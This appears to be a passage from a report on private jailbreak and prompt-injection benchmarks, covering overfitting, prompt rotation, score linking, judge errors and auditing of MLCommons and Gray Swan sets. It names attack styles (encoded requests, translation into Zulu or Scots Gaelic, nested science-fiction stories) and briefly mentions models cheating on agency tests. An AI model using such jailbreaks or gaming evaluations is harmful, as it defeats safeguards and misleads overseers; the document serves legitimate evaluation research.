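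### Would a company behave like a Kaggle contestant?

Kaggle contestants differ from developers mainly in what they gain from overfitting. A contestant who overfits to the public score gains nothing, because a separate set decides the prize. A developer that tunes its product to a private jailbreak set is judged on that same set and can advertise the result. Kaggle's results therefore show how people behave when overfitting isn't rewarded. Kaggle also limits how often contestants can submit, so the study can't show what would have happened without a limit.

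The competitions with large gaps mostly had very small test sets, and most jailbreak sets are small too, with well below 10,000 independent prompts. An error that is negligible in an ordinary competition may also be serious in a safety test. Few people will care if a program's accuracy is really 54% instead of 55%, but a safeguard that fails 2% of the time lets through twice as many attacks as one that fails 1% of the time.

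Some differences from Kaggle favour the jailbreak evaluator. Developers don't see the prompts, whereas Kaggle contestants see the questions. Building a new version of a leading model is expensive, and a company has better reasons to improve its safeguards than to please one evaluator. Roelofs and colleagues also found that differences between the data in the two parts of a Kaggle test set could cause larger gaps in scores than repeated testing did. Jailbreak tests have a similar problem because real attackers use techniques that are not in the set, and this would remain true even if every developer took the test only once.

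An evaluator with more than 10,000 varied prompts probably has little reason to worry about a developer that occasionally checks its progress. If the evaluator has only a few hundred prompts and the developer can order tests whenever it likes, the evaluator should assume that the published score is too good. Meta's tests of 27 versions show that a large company will run many private tests when the rules allow it and the ranking matters, though they don't prove that companies overfit on purpose.

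### Limits on test runs

BenchRisk lists unlimited runs as failure mode 46. McGregor and colleagues estimate that restricting or avoiding testing on demand cuts the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. BenchRisk credits AILuminate with such a restriction, but not WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning.

The credit depends on a yes-or-no question, so a limit of two tests a year earns the same credit as a limit of two a week. The calculations above suggest this difference matters a lot. NIST's face recognition tests generally allow one submission every four months. At that pace, a developer would need more than six years to collect 20 scores.

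A limit on runs also makes the test less useful to developers that want to improve their models. Ghosh and colleagues recommend AILuminate for continuous monitoring, which requires frequent testing. The practice set partly resolves this conflict, since developers can run it as often as they like and save the official test for versions they intend to release.

Singh and colleagues propose two rules for Chatbot Arena that would also suit a jailbreak evaluator. One is a public limit on the number of private versions, for example three at a time. With three equal versions and 264 prompts, the expected best score in the first example would be 8.4% instead of 6.5%. However, a developer could get around a limit on simultaneous tests by submitting three more versions the following week, so an evaluator would need to limit the total.

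The other rule is to publish every score, including those of versions the developer abandons. Readers could then see that a rate of 6.5% was the best of 20 and discount it. This wouldn't stop a developer from adapting to the test, but it would reveal heavy use of it. An evaluator that doesn't want to reveal unreleased products could publish just the number of runs.

The most effective rule would be to make the developer name its final version before the evaluator tests it on prompts that no earlier run has used. The earlier scores couldn't have helped the developer fit those prompts, so the result would be as trustworthy as a first test. But the evaluator has to keep enough prompts in reserve. If it held back half of a set of 264, the standard error of the final score in the first example would rise from 1.85 to 2.6 points, and each developer could have only one final test on unused prompts.

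## Replacing prompts while keeping scores comparable

An evaluator that tests every final version on unused prompts will eventually run out and have to write more. The new prompts may be harder or easier for a product to resist than the old ones. If a product's attack success rate then falls from 15% to 10%, its safeguards may have improved or the test may have become easier, and nobody can tell which from the two scores alone.

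### Three replacement schedules

The table compares three ways to maintain a private set of 1,200 prompts. Overlap is the share of current prompts that were also in the set at an earlier date.

| Schedule | Time a prompt stays in use | Overlap with three months earlier | Overlap with a year earlier | New prompts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole set once a year | 12 months | 100%, or 0% if a replacement falls in between | 0% | 1,200 |
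| Replace the oldest quarter every three months | 12 months | 75% | 0% | 1,200 |
| Replace the whole set on evidence of a leak | Until the evaluator detects a leak | 100% unless there was a leak | 100% unless there was a leak | None without a leak, apart from those needed to look for one |

The first two schedules need the same number of new prompts, and under both the average prompt has been in use for six months. But if the whole set leaks just after an annual replacement, the evaluator will use the leaked set for the next 12 months. Under the quarterly schedule, it replaces a quarter of the leaked prompts every three months, even if it never finds out about the leak.

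Overlap also makes comparison easier. A product tested in March and its successor tested in June would have 900 prompts in common, so the evaluator could compare the two products on those alone. But developers have had the most time to learn about these older prompts, and the successor may do better on them for that reason.

Under any schedule, the evaluator should retire prompts by age or at random, because dropping the attacks that no longer work changes the score. Suppose 120 of the 1,200 prompts work on a product, for a success rate of 10%. If the evaluator replaces 300 of the failures with new prompts that also work 10% of the time, the rate rises to 12.5% although the product hasn't changed.

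### Testing whether old prompts have worn out

The evaluator can check whether a developer has learned something about the old prompts by running used and fresh prompts of equal difficulty on the same model. A clearly lower success rate on the used prompts suggests a leak. If the rate has fallen equally on both, the developer has probably made the model more resistant to the techniques in general, which is a real improvement.

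The number of prompts needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates on used and fresh prompts. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430 prompts in each group. For a more robust product, telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300.

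The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same attack many times. If the prompts came in groups of five variations of the same attack, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the evaluator would need three times as many prompts, about 1,300 instead of 430.

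Equal difficulty is the harder condition to meet. The simplest solution is to write one large batch of prompts, use a random half and keep the other half in reserve. If the fresh prompts were written later, the evaluator can run both the old and fresh prompts on a reference model, which doesn't change and can't have learned from a leak. Any difference between its scores on the two groups must come from the prompts or from chance. This control adds its own sampling error, so the test could need about 1,000 prompts in each group.

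These checks weaken the case for waiting until there is evidence of a leak, because running them every quarter would use about 1,720 fresh prompts a year, more than the 1,200 needed to replace the whole set. The third schedule therefore saves work only for much larger sets, such as AILuminate's 12,000 prompts. An evaluator that checked ten developers' models every quarter should also expect about one false alarm a year.

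Replacing a quarter of the set every three months provides a similar check without extra resources, because each refresh leaves 300 fresh prompts next to 900 used ones. This gives about a 76% chance of telling 5% from 10%, provided the fresh prompts come from the same original batch. It is probably the best of the three schedules for a set of this size.

A reserve written in one batch also becomes outdated. After two years its prompts may still be secret, but attackers will have moved on to other techniques. The evaluator eventually has to add new kinds of attack, and then can no longer assume that old and new prompts are equally difficult.

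### Converting scores with reference models

Linking means adjusting scores from different versions of a test so they can be compared. The evaluator runs one or more reference models on both the old and new sets. Since those models haven't changed, a change in their success rates measures the change in difficulty.

Subtracting the difference in percentage points doesn't work well. If the reference models break 10% of the time on the old set and 16% on the new one, subtracting 6 points would give a product that scores 4% on the new set a rate of −2% on the old one. Log-odds avoid this problem:

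log-odds(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

For a new model that breaks 12% of the time on the new set, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The reference models' log-odds are ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) = −2.20 on the old set and ln(0.16 ÷ 0.84) = −1.66 on the new one. The new set is therefore harder by 0.54.
2. The new model's log-odds on the new set are ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) = −1.99.
3. Subtracting 0.54 gives −2.53, which corresponds to a success rate of about 7.4% on the old set.

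If an older product scored 10% on the old set, the new model is probably safer, although its raw score of 12% looks worse.

Linking adds uncertainty, because the reference models' rates are estimates too. With 1,000 independent prompts in each set and one reference model, the 95% interval around the 7.4% runs from about 5.4% to 9.9%. If the evaluator knew the change in difficulty exactly, the interval would be 6.2% to 8.8%.

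Using several reference models also lets the evaluator check whether the method works. Suppose one reference model scores 10% on the old set and 12% on the new set, while another scores 10% and 22%. If a new model scores 12% on the new set, its converted score on the old set is 10% based on the first reference model and 5.1% based on the second. When the reference models disagree that much, the evaluator shouldn't publish a converted score.

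### When reference models mislead

A reference model is useful only while the evaluator can still run exactly the same model. Commercial models are a poor choice because their developers can withdraw or update them. Open-weight models on a hosting service can also disappear, as happened to two that MLCommons had selected.

An unannounced update to the reference model does more damage than its withdrawal, because the evaluator may not notice the update. Suppose the reference model in the example would have scored 16% on the new set, but scores 10% because its developer has improved its safeguards. The new set then appears exactly as hard as the old one, and the new model's converted rate is 12% instead of 7.4%.

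The safest reference model is one whose weights the evaluator has downloaded and runs on its own machines with fixed settings. Even this model becomes less useful as attacks improve, because once nearly every prompt works on it, a stronger set can't raise its attack success rate much further. The evaluator therefore needs to introduce new reference models before dropping the old ones, and run both through at least one change of test set.

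New types of attack cause a more basic problem because they don't affect all models equally. Maple and colleagues describe a capability threshold for attacks that hide a request in a code. A weak model can't read the code and gives a harmless answer, while a stronger one understands the request and may comply. An evaluator that added many such attacks and measured difficulty with a small reference model would conclude that difficulty had hardly changed, even though the new set was much harder for the leading products.

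Attacks developed against weak models often fail on robust ones, as NIST also found in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. If an evaluator adds attacks that work only on weak models, the attack success rate might rise from 10% to 16% on a weak reference model but stay at 2% on a robust product. Linking would then convert the product's 2% to 1.2%, falsely suggesting a large improvement. Some of the reference models should be about as robust as the products being compared, and the evaluator shouldn't have used any of the reference models to develop the new attacks.

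The judge also has to stay the same. If an evaluator saves the old responses, it can switch to a better judge and rescore them without access to the old products.

### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate's grades work much like linking, because most of them depend on the ratio of a system's unsafe-response rate to the reference system's. With the numbers above, the new model's ratio is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75, so its grade is "Good". On the old set, the same ratio would give a rate of 7.5%, almost identical to the 7.4% from log-odds.

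The two methods differ more at high rates of unsafe answers. If the reference system gives unsafe answers more than a third of the time, no system can be graded "Poor", because that grade requires three times the reference system's rate. A harder set also makes "Excellent" harder to get, because the limit for that grade is fixed.

The grades in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* don't adjust for how hard the jailbreaks are. The results page gives cut-offs of 46.3%, 23.1% and 7.7%, which are 3, 1.5 and 0.5 times a reference rate of about 15.4%. The benchmark uses the same cut-offs for plain and disguised requests, which makes it easy to see how far jailbreaks lower a system's grade. They lowered it for 35 of 39 systems. But harder jailbreaks in a later version would lower grades again, even for systems that hadn't changed. To correct for this, MLCommons would have to divide each system's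 rate by the reference system's rate under the same jailbreaks.

The reference system can also change between versions. For version 0.5, MLCommons chose a capable open-weight model small enough to run easily. In version 1.0, according to Maple and colleagues, the reference system was the second-best of the smaller systems on plain requests. Because MLCommons chooses its systems by recent downloads, applying the same rule next time could easily lead to a different model.

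A changing reference is reasonable if a grade is meant to compare a product with its current competitors. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety given the state of the art. But such a grade can't show whether products are getting safer. If the reference rate fell from 15.4% to 8%, a system that stayed at 15% would drop from "Good" to "Fair".

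### MLCommons from version 0.5 to 1.0

MLCommons released version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025 and planned version 1.0 for early 2026. In February 2026 it published version 0.7, a classification of jailbreaks and a method for choosing them. MLCommons said this was not a benchmark release, so version 0.7 has no scores to compare. Version 1.0 followed in October 2026.

| Text-only tests | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
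|---|---|---|
| Systems | 39, unnamed | 8, named |
| Seed prompts | 1,200 in 12 hazard categories | 264 in 11 hazard categories |
| Attacks | Some used several messages | Single messages only |
| Judge | One model | Several models |
| Unsafe responses the judge missed | 17.1% | 16.4% |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 29.7% | 37.9% |
| Unsafe responses to plain requests | 20.1% | 11.1% |
| Unsafe responses under attack | 39.9% | 18.7% |
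| Resilience gap | 19.8 points | 7.6 points |

The resilience gap fell by more than half, but the two figures can't be compared because the systems, seed prompts, attacks and judge all changed. Maple and colleagues therefore warn against reading the fall as evidence of safer models. They also point out that the smaller systems in version 1.0 had a gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier result. Small models might be as vulnerable as before, but with so many changes the similarity could also be a coincidence.

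MLCommons could still link the two versions. It tested only open-weight models in both, so it could run a few of the same models on both sets of attacks and use one judge for all the responses. The models would need to include large ones, since the attacks in version 1.0 affected large and small models so differently.

The same problem is likely to return with version 1.1. MLCommons presents version 1.0 as a baseline for future comparisons, but it plans to again change the judge, the seed prompts, the systems tested and the range of attacks. Unless it runs both versions on some of the same systems, readers won't be able to tell progress in safety from changes in the test.

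Version 1.1 will take its seed prompts from AILuminate's secret official set instead of the practice set. This would also let MLCommons compare used prompts with fresh ones, if it selected seeds from both sets in the same way and applied the same jailbreaks. There would be little doubt that the two sets were equally difficult, since both come from one pool.

### Did Gray Swan's updates arrive?

In July 2025, Gray Swan said in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that it intended to keep its ART set as a private leaderboard and update it regularly through further competitions. In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues said they would try to update Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models.

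The first promise was still unfulfilled eight months later. Dziemian and colleagues, whose lead contributors work at Gray Swan, compared nine security benchmarks for AI agents and marked ART as having no updates. They credited only their own new benchmark with updates, which were planned but had not yet happened.

The Arena's set has fared better. The changelog of Gray Swan's tracker for 2 December 2026 lists results on Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark 2.0, presumably the successor to the Arena's original set, so at least one new version has come out. A quarterly schedule would have produced two or three by then, but the version number alone isn't enough to confirm that pace or to determine how many of the old attacks are still in the set.

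Evaluators can probably collect enough new attacks. Gray Swan has held a competition about every six weeks since September 2024, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for the relaunched platform. Turning the successful attacks into a new version with comparable scores takes additional work. If Gray Swan replaces all the scenarios and tests only the latest models, successive versions will share no prompts or models, and nobody will be able to link their scores. Including a few older models in each round would solve this.

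### Generating new sets automatically

Software can produce new prompts much faster than a competition. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, describe a system called JBDistill, which builds a set in three steps:

1. It starts with 200 plain harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.
2. Several existing attack programs turn these requests into a large pool of jailbreaks, using four small open models to develop them.
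3. A selection program tries the jailbreaks on the four models and keeps 500, for example those that break the most models.

To make a new version, the evaluator reruns the process with different random choices, or adds newer models and attack programs. There are versions for single messages and for longer conversations, but the results below are only for single messages, tested on ten models that weren't used to build the sets. Separability is the share of model pairs whose success rates have 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap.

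| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Average attack success rate | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests, no jailbreaks | 18.4% | 75.6% |
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| Those that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 71.1% |
| The best for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% |

The most effective set was the least useful for distinguishing models because its prompts jailbroke nearly all of them. An evaluator comparing products would probably do better with the last method, which is somewhat less effective but covers every request.

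Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing prompts. They built a second set that shared no prompts with the first and ranked the ten models again. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was 0.822, meaning that 41 of the 45 pairs of models stayed in the same order. Leaving a family of models out of the development process lowered related models' success rates by only 0.2 to 1.6 points.

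These results are encouraging for rotation, but the test was fairly easy. Attack success rates ranged from 7% to 97% across the models, and ranking such different models consistently is much easier than ranking two leading products that both resist nearly every attack. Scores can also shift while the ranking stays the same. Success rates rose as the researchers added development models and attack programs, so a set that includes newer attacks will tend to be harder, and the evaluator will still need to link its scores to those from earlier sets.

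It is also unclear how well regeneration protects against a developer that has trained on an earlier version. The new prompts have different wording, but they may share the style of the programs that wrote them. An evaluator could test this by training a model on one version and measuring how much better it does on the next. Since JBDistill uses public requests and attack programs, a developer could also generate its own practice prompts without any leak. An evaluator could make this harder by keeping its requests and some of its attack programs secret.

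### What a refresh costs

Prize money gives a rough idea of what human-written attacks cost. Gray Swan (2025) reports that it awarded $171,800 in the competition behind ART, and the prize pool for the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena was $40,000.

| Set | Prize money | Successful attacks | Attacks kept for the set | Prize money per attack kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | $171,800 | about 62,000 | 4,700 | $37 |
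| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | 8,648 | 2,679 | $15 |

At the Arena's price, replacing all 2,679 attacks every three months would cost about $160,000 a year, and replacing a quarter of them each time would cost about $40,000 a year. The 430 new prompts needed for one test of wear would cost between $6,400 and $15,700. These amounts are small for a government institute or a large AI company, though perhaps not for a small nonprofit.

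The true cost is higher, because prize money doesn't cover staff, software or the use of the models. The UK AI Security Institute also reviewed all the participants' appeals in the ART competition by hand. Many of the attacks are near-copies, so each distinct idea costs more than $15 or $37. But a competition also produces its own results, so it would be unfair to count the whole expense as the price of a new test set.

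Successful attacks on the most robust models are probably becoming more expensive. In the 2025 competition behind ART, the hardest model to break was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode, where 1.47% of attempts succeeded, or about one in 68. The corresponding rate was one in 200 for Claude Opus 4.5 in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, and about one in 330 for GPT-6.1 Terra in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition. The tasks differed, so this is only a rough trend. An evaluator that wants its next test set to challenge the best products needs attacks that work on the most robust models, and a fixed prize budget may buy fewer of them each time.

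## Checking a result that outsiders cannot rerun

Even if an evaluator replaces its prompts on time and links old and new scores correctly, readers have to take its word for the result. Outsiders can check a published score in two ways. They can rerun the test with the same prompts, judge and model to see whether they get the same score. They can also try to repeat the finding by testing the model with different prompts to see whether it looks about as weak.

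Outsiders can't rerun a secret test, but they can write their own jailbreaks and try them on the eight open-weight models in version 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. This can be a better check than a rerun, which reproduces any flaw in the original prompts or judge. But if one evaluator reports an attack success rate of 15% and another gets 30% with its own prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the second set was harder, one of the judges was wrong or somebody made an arithmetic mistake.

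Outsiders could settle much of a dispute over a test result by judging the saved responses again, as JailbreakBench's public archive allows. But the holder of a private test set has good reason not to publish the responses, because a harmful response can be dangerous in itself and can reveal the prompt.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons has written down its disclosure rules in unusual detail. The table shows how Maple and colleagues apply them to version 1.0.

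| Part of the test | Public | For authorised auditors and trusted researchers only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The classification of jailbreaks and the rules for choosing attacks | The attacks' identities and code, the disguised prompts, and which attack went with which seed prompt |
| Judge | Its stages, the scoring rubric, the rules for turning scores into verdicts, and its measured error rates | Its component models, their prompts, and the rules for combining their outputs |
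| Results | Each system's overall grade and resilience gap, plus averages across all systems for each hazard and attack category | Each system's results by hazard and by attack category |
| Evidence | The size and make-up of the sample that people labelled | The responses, human labels and scoring records |

Maple and colleagues report only one inspection of the withheld material so far, in which a member organisation reviewed the attack code. That organisation belongs to the consortium that made the test, and the judge's verdicts could be wrong even if the attack code is sound. MLCommons also showed preliminary results to outside experts before publication, but as part of a consultation on what to disclose.

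MLCommons treated each disclosure as irreversible and considered the worst harm it could realistically cause. Its criteria included how severe and widespread the harm would be and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. For weapons of mass destruction, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across all systems. For child sexual exploitation, however, it expects to publish results for each system in later versions, because child-safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

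MLCommons has adopted a member organisation's suggestion that sensitive results be published only with margins of error. Version 1.0 can't meet that condition, so MLCommons withheld each system's results for every hazard.

One obstacle is the small number of seed prompts, 24 per hazard. Suppose each prompt is disguised in 11 ways, giving 264 responses, and 18% of them are unsafe. If the responses were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points either way. If all 11 disguises of a prompt always got the same result, there would be only 24 independent results, and the margin would be about 15 points. The real margin is probably between the two.

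The other obstacle is the judge, which returns a yes or no without a measure of confidence. MLCommons could calculate a margin of error for sampling, but not one that included the judge's mistakes. The same judge produced the overall grades and resilience gaps that MLCommons does publish for each named system, so they have the same weakness.

### How far judge errors could move the score

The error rates that MLCommons measured for its judge (16.4% of unsafe responses missed, 37.9% of safe ones wrongly flagged) can't be used to correct the published scores. The lean towards false alarms is deliberate, since MLCommons preferred them to missed harms. Readers can still work out how much the judge's errors might matter:

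reported rate = (1 − m) × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true share of unsafe responses, m is the share of unsafe responses that the judge misses, and f is the share of safe responses that it flags. Under attack, the reported rate was 18.65%. The table assumes that m is 16.4%.

| Safe responses wrongly flagged (f) | True unsafe rate (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22.3% |
| 5% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 15% | 5.3% |
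| 18.65% | 0% |

All five rows fit the published total. The total alone can't rule out even a true rate of zero, which is implausible given how easily other testers have jailbroken some of these models.

The resilience gap is uncertain too. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses both with and without jailbreaks, the true gap would be about 10.3 points instead of the reported 7.6. But Maple and colleagues say responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses without jailbreaks and 12% with them, the true gap would be about 1.6 points.

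Grading each system relative to a reference system only partly absorbs the errors common to all systems, although Maple and colleagues argue that it does absorb them. Suppose a system's true unsafe rate is 5% and the reference system's is 10%, a ratio of 0.5, which earns "Very Good". With 10% false alarms for both, the reported rates would be 13.7% and 17.4%. The ratio would rise to 0.79 and the grade would fall to "Good". False alarms add a similar amount to every system's rate, which makes good and bad systems look more alike.

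The human labels also have problems. The 859 labelled responses came from only 15 seed prompts and cover only ten of the twelve attacks. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88 (1 would be perfect). They agreed less on the two scores underlying that verdict, with reliabilities of 0.54 and 0.63. One person then labelled the rest, so readers can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed.

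Outsiders who can't read the responses can miss how much a result depends on the scoring method, as one extreme case shows. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, but in only 4 (2.7%) according to a language model that assessed how specific and convincing the responses were.

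For one of the models, the researchers read the final responses and found that 31 of 50 just translated the request back into English. The program had counted them as successes because they contained no refusal. The more elaborate judges also disagreed with each other. A trained classifier found no successes for an attack based on nested science-fiction stories, whereas the language model found 56. Nguyen and colleagues point out that identifying the mistakes would require independent labels for individual responses, which outsiders can't make for a private set.

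### The grading errors in ART

Such errors have already affected a well-known private set. In April 2026, Anthropic published test results for its model Claude Mythos Preview in a system card, the report a developer issues with a new model. Some of the tests used prompt injections from ART, which Gray Swan built from its 2025 competition. Anthropic wrote in a caption that it and Gray Swan had "identified and corrected grading issues in the benchmark", and that the numbers may therefore differ from those in earlier system cards.

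The caption doesn't specify what caused the errors, how many there were, or whether they made models look better or worse. Readers therefore can't correct the older figures. It is also unclear whether the errors affected the scores Gray Swan had published for other companies' models.

Even a small error rate in the judge can greatly distort the results of this test, because the system card reports the chance that at least one of up to 100 attacks succeeds. Suppose a model resists every attack but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If those mistakes are independent, the reported chance of a break-in is 1% after one attack, 10% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The distortion is greatest for the most robust models, which have few real failures, so nearly every flag is a mistake.

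Anthropic was able to work with Gray Swan on the problem. A developer that receives only a percentage would have a much harder time, because evaluators find many faults by reading transcripts, the full records of what a model received and did. For example, CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US agency used AI tools to search transcripts and found cases where models had cheated on its tests.

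Some developers could check their own logs, but only if they had kept the prompts the evaluator wanted to hide from them. Better secrecy therefore makes a score harder to contest. MLCommons gives developers 14 days' notice before it publishes, and Maple and colleagues think developers should learn in general terms how their systems fail, but neither the notice nor a general description would reveal that a particular verdict was wrong.

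A developer could still test the judge without seeing any private prompts. It could collect its product's responses to practice prompts, have independent people label them with the published rubric, and ask the evaluator to run the hidden judge on the same responses. If the judge marked as unsafe 30% of the responses that people had labeled safe, the developer would have strong grounds for complaint. The evaluator should return only totals, because a verdict on each response would help the developer tune its product to the judge.

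The judge might be accurate on those responses but not on responses to jailbreaks. To check, the two sides could appoint a reviewer to read a random sample of the flagged responses in confidence and report how many verdicts were wrong.

### Publishing a fingerprint of the set

An evaluator can also make its results easier to check without giving up secrecy. One cheap method is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the set before testing and the prompts after retiring them:

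1. The evaluator adds a secret random value, called a salt, to each prompt and runs the result through a hash function. This produces a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter.
2. It publishes the strings before the test.
3. When it retires the prompts, it publishes them along with the salts.
4. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), it must be hiding, meaning it leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning nobody can feasibly open it to show different contents. The salt is important for hiding because without it, a developer could run every known jailbreak through the same function and see which ones were in the set.

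If the strings match, the evaluator had these exact prompts before the test and didn't change them afterwards. But it may have used only some of them, or none, and the judge may still have been wrong. The evaluator could also fingerprint the judge before the test, and the responses and verdicts immediately after it, so that it couldn't quietly change a verdict when a company complained. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes keeping such commitments on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

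Publishing the prompts later is harder for jailbreaks than for most tests. *LLM Olympiad* (2026), a proposal for a sealed AI exam, recommends publishing the rankings first and then the tasks, scoring scripts and testing software. Exam questions are usually harmless once the exam is over, whereas a retired jailbreak may keep working against every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. An evaluator may therefore have to withhold its most dangerous prompts from everyone except an auditor. The delay also means that the developer may have replaced the product by the time anyone can check the test.

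### An auditor's random sample

An auditor can check the set while it is still in use, and doesn't have to read all of it. If a share q of the items is faulty, the probability that n random draws miss every faulty one is

(1 − q)ⁿ

A faulty item might be a harmless request that the evaluator has labelled as harmful, or a disguise that garbles the request. If 5% of the items are faulty, an auditor who checks 60 at random has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding no faulty ones. So if the auditor checks 60 items and finds nothing wrong, readers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% are faulty. For the same confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty, the auditor would need to check about 300.

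The auditor can also sample the verdicts, which would largely solve the problem with MLCommons' error rates. Suppose the judge flags 18.65% of responses. The auditor reads 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones, and finds that 70% of the flagged responses and 2% of the unflagged ones are really unsafe. The true rate is then about

18.65% × 0.70 + 81.35% × 0.02 ≈ 14.7%

with a 95% margin of about 2 points either way. MLCommons labelled more than twice as many responses, but it did so to choose and test a judge. A random sample of the responses behind the published score would say much more about that score.

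An evaluator that chooses its own sample can leave out the bad items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a system called NoCherry that prevents this. The evaluator first registers a fingerprint of every item with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public network that nobody controls generates a random number, which determines the items the evaluator must reveal. If the evaluator can't produce one of them, it fails the audit.

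The evaluator could try to cheat by registering the same data several times, perhaps in a different order, and showing only the most flattering sample. If the auditor sees 100 items from a set of 1,000 that contains 10 bad ones, a single sample misses all the bad items 35% of the time, but at least one of five samples misses them all 88% of the time. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the auditor and the evaluator agree on a name for the audit in advance. Each server accepts only one set under that name, so the rule holds if at least one of the required servers is honest.

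NoCherry proves that the sample is a random draw from the registered set. The evaluator could still have registered a cleaner set than the one it used, so the auditor must also compare the fingerprints with the records of the test. Prompts that the auditor publishes are of little further use as a test, but the auditor can avoid this by reading them in confidence.

### Proof of which software ran

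The sealed computers described earlier can partly provide this missing link. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which Google ran private AILuminate prompts on its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model inside a sealed part of a cloud server. A second test used a private set from Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Unlike the earlier trial with GPT-2, this pilot protected both a company's proprietary model and other organisations' secret prompts.

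Anyone can build most of the software in the sealed part from its public source code and check that the fingerprint matches the one the chip signed. One honest person who gets a different fingerprint is enough to expose a substitution. Schnabl and colleagues would also put the signed results in a public registry, where users could look them up.

A signature of this kind is strong evidence that the agreed program produced the score, but not that the judge in that program is reliable. Trask and colleagues also assume that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. In their pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so a sceptical reader has to rely more on the chip maker.

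Buyers also need to know that the company is selling the same model that the evaluator tested. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a possible solution, in which the company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model and then proves that each answer came from that model. The proofs don't reveal the model, but the company would have to produce them for ordinary customers long after the test.

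### A second evaluator

None of these methods checks whether the finding holds for other jailbreaks. A second evaluator has to check that by testing the same products with its own test set and its own judge. If both evaluators find that product A resists jailbreaks better than product B, readers have less reason to worry that one set happened to suit A.

Agreement between two evaluators' rankings is stronger evidence when they rank more products. Two evaluators that ranked at random would agree on the order of two products half the time, but on the order of five products only once in 120 times. Their test sets also need to be independent, because two evaluators that collect jailbreaks from the same papers and websites may both overrate a developer that has studied those sources.

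Disagreement is harder to interpret, as the conflicting results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed. Even the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, an attack that rewrites the request had a success rate 32 points higher than the science-fiction attack. When they gave the science-fiction attack five attempts instead of one and cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower. Two evaluators that allow different numbers of attempts could therefore contradict each other without either making a mistake.

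The two evaluators could find the cause of a disagreement by running each judge on both sets of responses. Suppose the results for one product are:

| | First evaluator's judge | Second evaluator's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to the first set | 15% | 28% |
| Responses to the second set | 17% | 30% |

The evaluators would have published 15% and 30%, but nearly all the difference comes from the judges. Independent people could then label some of the responses the judges disagree on. The evaluators would have to show each other their responses, or at least run each other's judges, so each would have to trust the other with some of its secrets.

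### A practice set from the same source

AILuminate's practice set gives outsiders something they can rerun. A product that hasn't trained on either the practice set or the official set should get about the same score on both. If the prompts are independent and the same judge marks both sets, the two scores for a product with a true unsafe rate of 10% should differ by less than 0.8 percentage points 95% of the time. With only the public tenth of the practice set, the margin is about 1.8 points.

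A much larger difference would be a reason to investigate. If the practice score is better, the developer may have trained on the practice prompts. If the official score is better, the official prompts may have leaked. A mistake in running either test could also explain the difference. When the scores match, these problems are less likely, but the judge could still be wrong about both sets in the same way. Outsiders also can't run the hidden judge, and if they use another one, they may be measuring the difference between the judges.

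This check covers only plain requests, because MLCommons publishes no disguised prompts. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena's public kit is closer to a practice set of attacks, but all 95 of its attacks come from one open-weight model, so they are not a fair sample of the private ones.

### What the draft standards require

Official standards offer evaluators little guidance on which of these checks they owe the public. The most relevant project is ISO/IEC 42119-8, a planned international specification for testing AI systems that answer text prompts. Singapore proposed it, and SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* describes its aim as making test results easier to reproduce and compare. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists it as an approved work item, and a working group has prepared a draft. The published abstract covers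 red teaming, interpreting results and documentation, but doesn't mention secret test items.

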